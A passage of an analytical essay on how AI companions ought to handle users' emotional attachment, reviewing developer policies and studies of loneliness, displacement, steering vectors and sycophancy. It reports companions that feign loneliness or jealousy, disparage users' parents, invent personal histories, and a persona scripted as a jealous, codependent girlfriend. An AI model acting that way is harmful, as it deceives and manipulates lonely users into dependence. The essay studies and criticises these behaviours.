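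It seems more sensible to treat the section's prohibitions as absolute and to let the companion fulfil its duty to support by helping whenever Maya brings up other people. It would never tell her that she needs nobody else, and it would take an interest if she mentioned that a colleague had invited her for a drink. This reading fits OpenAI's description of root rules as mostly prohibitive. It also fits OpenAI's rule that a model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict, since inaction in a conversation presumably means leaving the subject alone.

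### OpenAI's reasons and its sample reply

Joanne Jang's June 2025 essay on human-AI relationships, published four months before the section on real-world ties, gives more of the reasoning. She separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to its users. The first question may have no answer at present, but design choices affect how conscious a model seems. A developer could make a model seem more alive by giving it an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death. Jang says OpenAI avoids this because it would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. She also doesn't want constant disclaimers. If someone asks the model how it is, it can say it's doing well, as people do in small talk.

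Jang also worries that people who get used to an endlessly patient listener may come to expect something different from each other and find it easier to withdraw from demanding relationships. She presents this as a possible unintended consequence and has no data showing that it is happening. Her concern would explain why the Spec protects the desire for human contact as well as the capacity for it, since users could come to see their friends as hard work without losing any social skill.

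OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations includes a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. The reply thanks the user and says the model is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things. It says real people can surprise, challenge and care for the user in ways that text on a screen can't, and that the user deserves that kind of connection. It ends by asking what makes talking to an AI feel easier.

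This reply takes the encouraging stance more insistently than the Spec's reply to the lonely user does. The situations differ, since one user reports a passing mood and the other compares AI with people directly. Still, the reply argues for human company without any information about the user's life. It lists what people can offer but none of the reasons someone might prefer a chatbot, which comes close to the selective emphasis that the Spec warns against. The closing question is probably the most useful part, because the answer could be anything from shyness to an abusive household. It might work better to ask Maya that question first and leave the rest until she has answered.

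OpenAI also says, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out keeping Maya online just to make money from her attention, but it doesn't settle whether her second hour is beneficial, or whether that should be judged by her opinion, OpenAI's estimate or a later measure of how she is doing.

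### Anthropic

Anthropic combines the encouraging stance with a limit on romance in its research posts and in the system prompts it publishes for Claude (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts). It describes emotional dependency as a pattern it wants to discourage, and it trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay. For ordinary conversation, Anthropic tells Claude in a system prompt from early 2026 not to foster over-reliance, ask people to keep talking, or express a wish that they would. So if Maya says goodnight, Claude should say goodnight back.

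In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship. It classed about 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning that people came with an emotional or psychological need, such as advice about a relationship or someone to talk to. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. The last figure is a poor measure of demand, because Claude's training discourages such requests and people who want a romantic partner have good reason to go elsewhere. Anthropic counted conversations rather than people, as it did in its later study of disempowerment.

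Anthropic's study found that Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, mostly for safety reasons. Anthropic sees a benefit in this, since people can raise painful subjects without fear of judgement, but it also raises a concern close to Jang's, that "endless empathy" could change what people expect from human relationships. The study also found that long conversations that began as counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship, so a policy based only on why someone opened the chat would miss these cases.

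The two companies differ most on romance. OpenAI's root rule depends on how a relationship affects the user, whereas Anthropic's policy depends on the kind of interaction. A model can recognise a romantic roleplay far more easily than it can detect that someone has stopped seeing friends, so Anthropic's policy should be easier to apply consistently. But Claude will also discourage people who would have come to no harm, such as a happily married user who enjoys an occasional love story. The policy also leaves unclear which interactions count as romantic. A novelist may want help with a declaration of love, and Maya's "You're the only one I want to talk to" may not be romantic.

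### Google and the companion firms

Google has stated limits on companionship and intimacy for minors who use Gemini, its general assistant. Its guidelines for the Gemini app also rule out explicit sexual material for everyone. Together these amount to the limiting stance for teenagers, but they leave open how Gemini should handle affection with adults. Maya's message contains nothing sexual, so a model could follow both sets of limits and still tell her that she is the only one for it too.

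Replika is closest to the serving stance. The company advertises a companion that is "always on your side" and lets users choose the kind of relationship they want, including a romantic one. An advertisement isn't an instruction to a model, and a good friend can be on Maya's side and still ask about her cousin. But a user who chose a partner on those terms might reasonably feel cheated by a companion that kept sending them back to other people. Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and later restored it for existing users, which shows how quickly a company can change its stance towards people who have already built a relationship around the old one.

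Character.AI puts a notice in its chats that the characters are not real people, and in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. Users write most of the characters, so a character's creator may do more than the company to decide whether it flirts with an adult user, comforts them or asks after their friends. The notice helps someone who thinks a person is typing, but it does less for someone like Maya, who can know that her companion is an AI and still want to talk to nobody else.

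xAI went furthest in the other direction. In July 2025, it added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok app, with an affection score that rose as users engaged with the character and unlocked more intimate content. Instructions for Ani that circulated online that month told the model to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. xAI did not present these instructions as a policy on emotional reliance, and their wording may have changed since. If they were genuine, they asked for much of what OpenAI's section prohibits. They also go beyond the serving stance, because a character that is jealous by design asks for the user's exclusive attention whether or not the user wanted to give it.

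These differences limit what any one developer's rules can achieve. If Maya disliked being asked about her cousin, she could install another app within minutes and tell it the same things. Losing the history she had built up with her old companion might be enough to stop her from switching, but someone three weeks into the habit would have much less to lose.

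## Serving the attachment as the user expresses it

Someone who drops one companion because it kept asking about her family, and installs another that doesn't, has chosen the serving stance for herself. One argument for respecting that choice is that people rarely interfere in each other's relationships. Maya's friends might find her boyfriend dull, but few would feel entitled to limit the time she spends with him. Adults also spend evenings on novels, dogs and online games without being asked to show that this makes them better at friendship. It seems odd to hold a companion to a stricter standard just because it can reply.

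Comfort is also valuable in itself. Loneliness is painful, so easing it for an evening helps Maya even if nothing else in her life changes. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said it felt like getting a new friend after losing someone close in real life. The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed reported better well-being and fewer symptoms of mental health disorders. Some also said the relationship had given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. But critics can cite the same interviews, because participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit or said they had become less interested in dating people.

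The argument is strongest for people with few alternatives. Advice to talk to someone you trust doesn't help if you have no such person, and someone who is housebound, works nights or lives with a hostile family may have only the companion to talk to. An autistic 20-year-old in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* talked to his companion about relatives who did not seem to understand his autism. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

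For people like him, a companion that holds back can feel like one more rejection. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that telling a lonely user that the chatbot isn't human could deepen the distress that brought them there. They are describing a possible harm, and they call for research on how and when to give such reminders, but their argument does mean that a cautious reply carries risks too.

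### What serving asks of the companion

The companion follows the user's lead on how close to get. If a user, Maya, opens with a joke, it jokes back, and if she has had a bad day, it asks what happened. When she writes, "You're the only one I want to talk to," it can answer, "I'm glad you came. Tell me about today." If she wants a love story, it plays its part. If she says she is going to a party, it wishes her a good time. The next evening, it matches her mood, even if she is more distant than the night before. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* similarly recommends that companions adjust their intimacy to the user's and stop trying to raise it.

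A companion can comfort a user without agreeing with everything she says. One woman in that study said that whenever she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion told her she was right and he was wrong. She enjoyed having someone on her side, but the companion had heard only her account and could have sympathised with her without judging him.

A companion can be honest about being an AI without including a disclaimer in every reply, but it should not make false claims that the user may believe. "There's nowhere I'd rather be tonight" is kind, but it implies that the companion could have been somewhere else. The autistic user's companion told him that its own family had seemed to hate its autism too, but it had no family. It could have told him truthfully that many autistic people describe the same thing, which might have comforted him just as well.

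Fiction is a harder case, because an invented detail can be harmless to one user and misleading to another. One participant was travelling alone when her companion recommended a restaurant and said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew this was made up and still felt less lonely. Another asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it definitely would, and she concluded that it probably did love her. Four of the 16 participants made statements suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

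A companion that serves the attachment as the user expresses it therefore can't assume that every user knows which parts are fiction. It can stay in character while the user is plainly playing, but it should answer truthfully once she asks a sincere question or starts making real plans around the fiction. If Maya asks whether it gets lonely when she is out, it can tell her that it isn't waiting for her. This may disappoint her a little, but it also means she can go out without feeling guilty.

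### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best experimental support for the serving stance comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they assigned people to a single activity for 15 minutes and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after. Some participants chatted with an AI. Others chatted with a chatbot posing as a human, and the analysis included only those in this group who believed it was human.

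| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the AI and talking to a person reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the drop after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each. The person was a stranger recruited through the same online job site, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

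A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested what produced the relief. All participants used GPT-4, but with different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points out of 100, and a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Participants rated how heard they felt at an average of 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant.

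Warmth matters, at least over 15 minutes. But the assistant was instructed to avoid personal interaction altogether, which nobody proposes for Maya. A companion that listened warmly and then asked about her cousin might make her feel just as heard. The experiment is good evidence against coldness but provides little evidence on whether serving works better than encouraging.

The relief also seems short-lived. In a third experiment, participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and their loneliness fell by an average of about six points per session. Loneliness also drifted down over the week among people who only filled in the daily questionnaire. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the benefit as acute and says it does not accumulate across sessions.

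This may explain why studies that measure loneliness weeks later are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students felt less negative after chatting with it than after journaling. But only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. De Freitas points out that these pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that AI companions might do more for isolated groups such as older adults.

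Two other experiments compared daily chats with no chatbot use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks ended up no more or less lonely than people who played word games. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They rated the conversations as pleasant but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also saw less of friends and family. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links sustained companion use to lower well-being through the same loss of contact.

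The two results may be compatible, since a very large experiment can detect effects that a smaller one would miss. The French researchers also assigned people to chat whether or not they wanted to, so many participants were presumably not lonely to begin with. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The pilot fits the argument about people with few alternatives, though it is much weaker evidence than a large experiment.

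### The OpenAI and MIT trial

None of these experiments varied how a companion expresses closeness over several weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In this trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked.

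For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice, including the engaging one, were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open conversation did.

These results count against the view that a warmer chatbot always creates more dependence, but they don't show that a chatbot should serve the attachment as the user expresses it. Plain text ChatGPT was the most empathetic of the three versions, showing empathy in about 47% of its messages, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also reminded users of the value of human connection more often than the voices did. The engaging voice more often ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space. Because each version mixed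 serving the attachment with other behavior, the trial can't isolate the effect of meeting an attachment on the user's terms.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonelier participants may have chosen to talk for longer. Loneliness and socialising also fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so this could be due to the season. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, compared with Maya's two hours.

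### The steering-vector trial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how much closeness a model should offer. The researchers made one model more or less "relationship-seeking" in measured steps. Relationship-seeking traits included using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, confiding in the user and appearing invested in the relationship.

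The method works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. The team took Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave it nearly 16,000 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. From these it learned a single list of numbers, the steering vector, which the researchers then added at one layer of the model:

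new activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes the replies warmer, a negative λ makes them colder, and zero leaves the model's usual behavior unchanged. The trial used five settings from −1 to +1. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but a user can persuade a model to abandon them. When the researchers simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", the steered models barely changed, while models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

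The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had just one session and answered questions again a month later.

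At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because participants had come to find the distant models more engaging. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after another 11 or 12 sessions, though they may well level off first. The relationship-seeking models also improved mood by 2.53 percentage points more than the distant ones, and this benefit shrank over the month too.

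Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the warmer models were about six points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person would develop it for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

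After four weeks, the warmer models made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed their feelings ended up slightly worse off than people who discussed policy, apparently because the policy group improved. The emotional conversations may therefore have been more a missed opportunity than a source of harm.

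A defender of the serving stance can fairly reply that the trial found no harm from warmth on average. The trial also used a mild measure of "wanting", which was whether participants agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something without depending on it. The trial also gives some support to the worry about rejection. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other models.

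More importantly, a relationship-seeking model differs from one that serves the attachment a user expresses. The vector pushed every reply towards intimacy, even when the user was happy to keep things light, and it encouraged the model to claim experiences it never had. A companion that only matched Maya's own warmth might produce less attachment, or just as much, because she starts out so warm. The participants were also a cross-section of the public who were paid to chat, so the averages could hide larger benefits or harms among people who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

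### Where serving turns into cultivating

A companion goes from serving an attachment to cultivating it when it creates a need for closeness that the user did not bring to it. De Freitas's distinction between people's motives for seeking comfort when they are upset and for giving comfort when someone else is helps tell the two apart. An available, validating and empathetic companion appeals to the user's motives for seeking comfort, while one that acts hurt or lonely appeals to the motives for giving it, so the user stays partly because leaving feels unkind. He recommends keeping the comforting features and removing simulated distress and appeals to guilt.

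In one of many examples from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a student told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it had started to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he got busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another user's companion acted so jealous of her real boyfriend that she started calling him her "boy best friend" in the chat, because it reacted a little better to that. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the teenager knew the chatbot wasn't real.

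Companions can also cultivate attachment by disparaging other people. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious such an experience was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her. This response gave her a reason to confide in her parents less, when she had asked for support over a concert.

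Some cases fall in between. A student told her companion she was worried that she would still be single at college and die alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet lots of cool people, and added, "you have me." She said that was when it began to seem more like a person than a tool. Later, when she said she would like to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her but reminded her that until then she always had it. Both replies are kind, and a friend might say the same, but they steer her back to the companion when she is thinking about other people.

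Users can also feel responsible for a companion that has asked for nothing. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes people who feel obliged to protect their companion's memories even though they doubt that it is real. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it, and who wrote that he had been negligent in creating something that depended on him. The companion would have served him better by telling him plainly that he owed it nothing than by just staying silent about its needs.

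Some people want to be needed. The paper on the UBC trial suggests that texting a fellow student worked because it let people give support as well as receive it, which a chatbot can't offer. A user might therefore ask for a companion that needs looking after, and serving the attachment as she expresses it would seem to mean giving her one. That is probably fine as a game she has chosen, like a virtual pet. But if the companion presents its needs as real, she may give up an evening with friends because it seems distressed, though as far as anyone can tell her visit doesn't help it.

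### Whether training on approval allows a companion to serve

A developer could accept all these distinctions and still end up with a companion that cultivates attachment. Suppose raters compare two replies to Maya's goodnight, "Sleep well" and "Sleep well, I'll miss you." If slightly more of them prefer the second, training makes such replies more likely, and this happens across thousands of other comparisons.

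The steering trial suggests this worry is realistic. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking replies have their greatest advantage. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Warmth may also increase flattery. As the researchers moved the steering from its coldest test setting to its warmest, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%.

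Participants preferred a moderately relationship-seeking model to the most intense one, so training on their ratings would probably not produce constant declarations of love. But attachment and the desire for future AI companionship also peaked at the moderate setting. A developer that followed the ratings would end up near the level of warmth that made people most attached, with no measurable gain in their well-being after a month.

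Collecting ratings after several weeks would help, since much of the early advantage had faded by then. But people still found the warmer models more engaging at the twentieth session, and the companion may have influenced what they wanted by then. Later ratings also wouldn't settle the conflict between what Maya wants tonight and what she wants for her life. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit smoking. Similarly, a thumbs-up from Maya at midnight reflects only what she wants at that moment.

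A developer can avoid part of the problem by training the companion against some behaviours however highly users rate them. This can work for claims of loneliness, jealousy of a boyfriend and complaints about the user's parents, because they are visible in the text of a reply. The developer could also let Maya set the level of warmth herself and keep it there until she changes it, which suits a stance that claims to follow her wishes. A rule against "you have me" is much harder to write, because a frightened student may need to hear it one night but it may keep her at home the next.

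## Encouraging human ties and other support

A frightened student who needs to hear "you have me" tonight may also want help getting out of the house tomorrow, and the encouraging stance tries to provide both. It rests on two claims that need checking: that time with a companion reduces time with people, and that a companion's encouragement helps counter this.

### How to encourage someone well

When Maya writes, "You're the only one I want to talk to," a good reply starts with how she feels. The companion might say, "That sounds like a lonely day. What happened?" and listen to her answer before mentioning anyone else. If it brings up her cousin in the first line, Maya could fairly conclude that it is trying to hand her off.

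But it shouldn't wait too long. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either a flattering AI or a neutral one, and then to imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. Both effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), but they suggest that a very comforting companion could leave Maya with nothing she still wants to tell her cousin. The companion could leave her something to discuss with her cousin by asking what her cousin would think.

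Asking about particular people also helps. "Is there anyone you could talk to?" is easy to answer with a no. Asking Maya whether she misses the dinners with her cousin gives her something to respond to and a chance to say what is in the way. Often a user has people to talk to, but something else stops them. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Most were already in treatment, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. Telling such a person that their friends care about them doesn't address this worry. The companion could ask what Maya thinks her cousin would mind about a phone call, or suggest something that doesn't require her to talk about her problems, like seeing a film.

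Fear of judgement is another obstacle. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people talk for five minutes about a recent emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Beforehand, participants expected a human listener to be more judgemental than an AI. After the conversation, those who had talked to a stranger rated human listeners as much less judgemental than they had expected. The researchers had told the listeners to be supportive, so the result may not hold for Maya's cousin, who has had no such instruction. Still, a companion probably can't correct this fear by reassurance alone, because participants changed their minds by talking to a person.

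If Maya says she misses the dinners but that getting in touch would be awkward after so long, the companion can help her write a message: "Sorry I disappeared. Are you free for dinner next week?" Maya edits it as she likes and sends it herself. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI to help them communicate with others, offers modest support for this kind of help. About half the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships. Those who found it helpful tended to use AI less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it.

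The size of the step a companion suggests should depend on how ready the user is. Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, gathered accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts. They use the "stages of change" model, in which a person moves from not considering a change to considering it, preparing for it and acting. They argue that a responsible chatbot makes the person more ready to take a positive step while defusing any harmful one. The same idea applies outside a crisis. If Maya hasn't decided whether she misses the dinners, it is too early to offer her a draft message, so the companion need only ask a question.

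A few days later, the companion can ask whether Maya's cousin replied. This shows that the suggestion was sincere. Following up matters most if the cousin never answered, because Maya took that risk partly on the companion's advice. If she says she doesn't want to talk about her cousin, the companion should drop the subject and remember her answer so that it doesn't ask again the next week.

### Why stock referrals fail

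By contrast, a familiar reply is: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. Please consider reaching out to a friend, a family member or a mental health professional." It names nobody and offers no help with contacting them. It also leaves Maya with nothing to answer, so the conversation tends to end there. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) finds that standardised responses can break the sense of authenticity that users want. Even OpenAI's much warmer sample reply recommends human company only in general terms.

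A referral can also send people to help they already have. Most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had a clinician, so it would have been more useful for the chatbot to ask whether they had told their clinician what they had just told it.

When someone is in immediate danger, the companion should point them to a crisis line or emergency services, even if they don't want it to. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more severe people's clinical problems were, the less they wanted an AI to escalate a crisis. A chatbot that gives the number and closes the conversation may lose these people, so it seems better to give the number and keep talking. Participants also ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests the companion can say plainly that it is worried about what the user has written.

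### Help beyond friends and family

Maya's cousin is only one option. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes* describes a procedure used in an English trial. Participants first mapped the people in their lives. They then answered questions about their interests and the support they needed, and a facilitator used a database to connect them with local groups and activities. A companion could do much of this in conversation. It could ask Maya whom she sees in an ordinary week, including colleagues and neighbours she barely knows, and then look for a choir or a climbing class near her. It can't replace the facilitator entirely, because a facilitator who asks how the first session went also provides human contact.

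Activities such as choir practice suit people who worry about being a burden, because no one there expects them to talk about their lives. There is also some evidence for organised groups. *Social connection interventions and depression in young adults* reviews programmes including Groups 4 Health, an in-person programme for students. Its participants had better social functioning afterwards than a control group.

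Clinicians are harder to reach. Some of the people in Ajmani and Nguyen's study had turned to AI because they had no access to a mental health professional, and recommending one does little for someone facing a long waiting list. The companion can still help Maya prepare for an appointment, for example by listing what she wants to say, which should probably include the two hours she spends chatting every night.

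### Whether AI use displaces human contact

Researchers call it displacement when a user gives an AI time or disclosure that would otherwise have gone to people. Maya's companion has less lost human contact to make up for if her two hours with it replaced television than if they replaced time with her cousin.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether AI use displaces human contact. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person, felt better supported, and worked about as much as before. Two weeks after the experiment, when they were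 free to use AI again, they were still less lonely. Their mood and wider well-being did not measurably change.

This experiment was about everyday use. 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some people asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. This suggests that an AI can replace contact with people even when the user isn't emotionally attached to it. Asking someone for this kind of help is also a good thing for a companion to suggest, since Maya may find it easier to ask her cousin for a recipe than to say that she is lonely.

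We can learn much less from the experiment about what Maya would do without her companion. She might call her cousin, or she might spend a bad day alone. The researchers enrolled only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. More of the 14-day group finished the study (86%, against 74%), although an analysis that corrected for this gap gave similar results. When the 14-day group described in their own words how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the answers reported little or no change.

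Zhang and colleagues studied people who are more like Maya. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and a difference of one standard deviation in that time went with about 0.14 in well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

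0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of well-being

The study also can't show which came first, because it measured time in person only at the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. Someone might have started chatting more because their friends had moved away. That would fit *The Rise of AI Companions*, which found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Each may also affect the other. A 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots for company, which may then make them lonelier.

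*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a three-week experiment that compared Replika with word games, seems to point the other way. It found no difference in loneliness and no significant difference in social health between the groups. The Replika users did report a greater wish to connect, scoring 1.95 on a five-point scale after a week, against 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks.

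This result is weak evidence that chatting makes people want human company. The gap had disappeared by day 21. The scale measured whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", without specifying that the company should be human. A participant who was looking forward to the next chat with Replika could have scored highly.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that daily personal conversations with an AI made participants in a French trial lonelier, and that they ate more of their dinners alone. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some of these conversations may feed grievances or prolong brooding, which leaves a person less inclined to call somebody or go out.

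| Study | Comparison | Loneliness | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI, against one | Fell slightly | Rose |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats for 28 days, against usual habits | Rose | Fell |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study* | Daily chats with Replika for 21 days, against word games | No significant difference | No direct measure of time |
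| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier against lighter users, about a year apart | Part of a well-being score that was lower with heavier use | Lower with heavier use |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. One compared chatbot use with word games, which also keep a person alone with a screen for ten minutes. If chatbots displace human contact only by taking up time, the games would displace just as much, and the two groups would show no difference. The French trial compared chatbot use with ordinary life, so it could detect the effect of lost time as well as any effect specific to chatbots.

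The word-game experiment was also small. Its analysis covered 78 chatbot users and 77 word-game players. The usual formula for the smallest difference that an experiment with *n* people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

This gives about 0.45, more than four times the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment. An effect as small as the one in that experiment could easily have gone undetected. Zhao and colleagues had larger groups and measured each person several times, which reduces noise. But they planned their study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so the exact size of their result is uncertain.

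The studies also involved different people. Giving a chatbot to someone who never wanted one may have a different effect from taking one away from someone with a settled habit. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. I wouldn't assume that removing AI has the opposite effect of adding it.

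An AI companion can also displace human ties without reducing the time a user spends with people. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering AI spent as much time with others as users of a neutral one, but enjoyed it slightly less (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users felt almost as well understood by the flattering AI as by the people in their lives, which seemed to explain part of the difference. If Maya's companion agrees with everything she says, persuading her to have dinner with her cousin may not help much, because her cousin will argue with her and she may enjoy the evening less.

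Users may also become less inclined to confide in other people. Shi and colleagues analysed data from the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial. After 28 days, the share who said they would choose to talk to a person about personal issues had fallen from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those assigned to personal topics, it fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, while it barely changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. These are stated preferences, so the participants may still have confided in their friends as much as before.

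The evidence suggests that AI use does displace some human contact, but the average effect is small. The evidence is weakest for people who are deeply attached to a companion, because no experiment has taken a companion away from them. Maya's companion has good reason to ask about the dinners, but it shouldn't assume that it caused them to stop.

### Whether encouragement leads to more contact

Even if companions displace human contact, a few well-chosen questions may not bring it back. No published trial seems to have given some people a chatbot that encourages human contact and others one that doesn't, then compared how much contact each group had.

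Shi and colleagues propose that an AI should remind users to reach out to people when a conversation turns emotional, but they did not test this. They also found that people whose chatbot offered support resources more often were more likely to prefer AI for personal issues afterwards, and less likely to choose a person. The most likely explanation is that people with more troubles received more referrals and also came to rely on the chatbot more. Still, the result means that developers can't judge success by counting referrals.

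The closest test of software that urges people to socialise is the Nod app, which set students "social challenges". Of the programmes reviewed in *Social connection interventions and depression in young adults*, Nod was the only one with no overall effect on social connection, although it may have protected the loneliest students a little. Students completed very few of the challenges. A companion that helps the user write a message to someone and asks about it later might do better, but this is a guess.

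Future trials will need to measure users' contact with other people directly. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* reviews 47 articles and finds that loneliness was the most commonly measured outcome. Twelve studies reported reductions and eight had mixed or non-significant results. But a reduction in loneliness doesn't show that a companion has encouraged human ties, because loneliness can fall when someone sees more of their friends or when they enjoy talking to the machine.

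### When encouragement goes wrong

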